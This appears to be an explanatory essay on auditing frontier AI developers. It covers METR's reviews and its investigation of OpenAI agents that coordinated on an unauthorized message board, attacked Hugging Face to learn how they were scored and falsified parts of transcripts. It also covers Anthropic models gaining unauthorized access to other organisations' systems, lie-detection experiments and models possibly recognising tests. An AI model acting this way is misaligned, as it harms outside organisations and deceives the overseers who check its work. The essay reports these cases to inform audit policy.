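METR's terms of access have varied a good deal, even within its work on Anthropic. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview staff. Comparisons of METR's verdicts over time need to account for these differences, because a more critical verdict could reflect better access rather than a riskier model.

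Outside reviews can also improve the documents they examine. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and published both its original review and an updated one.

### Three researchers and seven questions

OpenAI allowed a different kind of review after its models attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions, mostly about what the AI agents did and why, within an agreed scope.

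The visit was originally planned for two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, first to clarify how it had compiled the data, then to give them a fuller set of transcripts. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorized message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

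With these resources, the researchers established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored their tests. An incident form with a "short and plain" description would probably not contain this much detail.

The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's planned fixes. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. The investigators therefore couldn't test whether it would do the same thing under different conditions. The records were missing some activity, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated.

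According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and check whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

Apparently 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack, but a regulator couldn't use this as a general failure rate. The agents read each other's messages and gave each other assignments, so their choices weren't independent, and the attack is closer to a single observation than to 700 for estimating how often such attacks happen. Many of the agents had also accidentally received impossible tasks.

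Preparing for an outside review can lead a developer to find evidence it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth in August, after it noticed while assembling material for METR that the search had missed some transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

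### How much access, data and computing power auditors need

Developers and auditors mostly argue about access to models. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with less access could compensate with more data or computing power. Their auditors were small neural networks trained to do three different jobs.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to find out | How far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | Whether the developer answered a query with the model's response to a different one | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
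| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the auditor's network | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

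The researchers used the size of the auditor's network to represent its computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only a model's answer. At the next level, it also saw the score or word probabilities behind the answer. At higher levels, it saw the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations, starting with the layer nearest the answer. They ran each combination of access, data and network size 64 times.

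In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between two averages of the model's answers. If a hiring tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, for example, the gap is 0.10. More access reduced the auditor's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and for networks with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. An error of 0.10 could hide the whole gap in the example. Access probably mattered little because the main problem in estimating such a gap is having too few answers.

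For the other two tasks, the researchers measured success with a score called AUROC. In the lie task, this is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

An auditor that saw only the answers scored about 0.5 at detecting manipulation, no matter how much data or computing power it had. Access to the scores underlying the answers raised that result by 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the answer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, perhaps because it held information about the query that later layers had lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a bigger network rarely helped.

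When an audit relies on answers supplied by the developer, the developer could substitute a plausible answer from another query, and the auditor may be unable to detect this from the answers alone.

In the lie task, the researchers instructed language models to answer truthfully or to deceive, using statements whose truth the models could normally judge. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to the hidden layer nearest the reply raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

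| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Here, 30 times as much data raised the score without the layer to 0.90, close to the 0.92 reached with it. When the auditor had 3,000 transcripts, a network 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

The trade-off between access and data depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule that gave every auditor the same access could therefore produce audits of quite different quality.

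With the most training data and full access, the auditor's average score fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lies it had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. When models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they would normally give, the auditor did about as well as guessing. More training data often made it slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, perhaps because it had learned details specific to the lies it trained on. A high score on a laboratory test of lie detection is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would catch a model that deceived its developer for reasons nobody anticipated.

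Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. The Illinois law covers access to materials but sets no minimum for queries or computing power. Such minimums matter because auditors can need heavy usage to examine the materials, as the researchers in the OpenAI investigation did to get through the transcripts.

The experiments can't supply the minimums themselves. The small classifiers had five inputs and synthetic training data. The language models were real, but the task came from a benchmark and covered only one audit objective. Training the auditor also required knowing the right answers, and a real auditor has no list of a model's undetected lies. Other methods might do better with the same resources, so the results don't show the most an auditor could achieve.

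### How much confidence an audit deserves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | What it involves | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company tells the auditor | Yes, and recommended as the baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
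| 3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

METR's October review probably belongs near the bottom of this scale because it relied on Anthropic's own report. METR's November study met more of the second level's requirements, though METR didn't use these labels.

The levels describe confidence in a finding, and an auditor could be highly confident that a model is dangerous. A regulator pooling audits would therefore need both the finding and the level from each one. If one developer got a good result at level 1 and another got a slightly worse one at level 2, the second result might be worse only because the auditor was more thorough.

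Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria where necessary, not just check the ones a company prefers. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding remains valid. A finding might, for example, stop being valid once the developer gives a model internet access or replaces a filter. Stating these conditions would help a regulator setting thresholds avoid combining current results with results about systems that no longer exist.

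### Common formats and government tests

Audit results will be hard to combine unless auditors report the same things. The Illinois law requires developers to publish risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes the summaries easier to collect, but it doesn't require developers to use the same tests or units. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard report structure covering an audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Goyal and colleagues mention "audit cards", a proposed format that includes how much access the evaluators had.

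A format for setting thresholds would also need to include the counts behind each result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that shows what a useful record might contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Task | Retrieve protected data from a simulated network |
| Internet access | On |
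| Safeguards against cyber misuse | Off |
| Number of runs | 43 |
| Runs with unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations | 9 |

Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. The rate applies only to this setup, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

A government could run the same test on every developer's model, as the Federal Reserve does with banks. Developers might train their models to do well on it, so the government would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.

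Two parties can use the same test and still disagree about what its result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested. A threshold based on their lower rate of misbehavior would be reassuring only if better training was the cause.

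For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. In a later progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents on two scales, one for how deceptive the agent was and one for how far it knowingly exceeded its instructions. Such ratings depend on judgement, but a single assessor can at least apply the same judgement to every company.

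METR thinks regular assessments of whole companies are more promising than a single check when a model comes out. A model can cause harm inside a company before its release, a period that a check at release doesn't cover. With regular assessments, a regulator could also see whether risk was rising from one to the next.

### Confidentiality

Developers can have good reasons to keep evidence private, as Anthropic argued about its November redactions. OpenAI also limited METR to publishing 30 of the more than 100 excerpts of its models' raw reasoning in the private report.

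Evidence can be withheld from the public but still shared with the state. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could share full reports with company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Access to particularly sensitive material could be limited to a few members of the audit team, who would view it on the company's premises. Illinois has adopted the on-site part of this approach but gives officials no clear right to the full report. A regulator there would have to set a threshold using only evidence that developers were willing to disclose to it.

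METR's arrangement with Anthropic in November allowed METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Illinois requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, so its published audits should give readers similar information.

### Independence and the shortage of auditors

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

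METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI provided the computing credits. METR's website lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies that have given it access and computing resources. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but METR admits in a footnote to the investigation that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

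METR has published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including that Anthropic's February report was inadequate and that its models may have crossed a threshold. METR also discloses far more than most auditors do about its ties to developers and the terms it works under. This is evidence of honesty in those cases, but Anthropic could still withdraw METR's access after an unwelcome report.

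Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges emphasizes that Anthropic could dismiss its evaluators, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

Illinois makes audits compulsory, so a developer can't avoid them by refusing to cooperate, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. The platform X changed auditors after receiving negative conclusions in the EU. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the AI industry. They also propose an official body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, and new ways of paying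 auditors to make them less dependent on their clients.

Stricter independence rules could worsen the shortage of qualified auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or have worked with them. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors for particular specialties and letting firms form teams. An accounting firm could then examine a developer's internal controls while specialists test the developer's models.

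Few companies will need these audits, so a small number of good teams could cover them. But the OpenAI investigation took three experts six days on site for one incident, and they still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. An annual audit of a whole company would be a much larger job. AI tools will probably do more of the work as they improve, but someone would still have to check a sample of it by hand, especially if the audited company supplied the tools.
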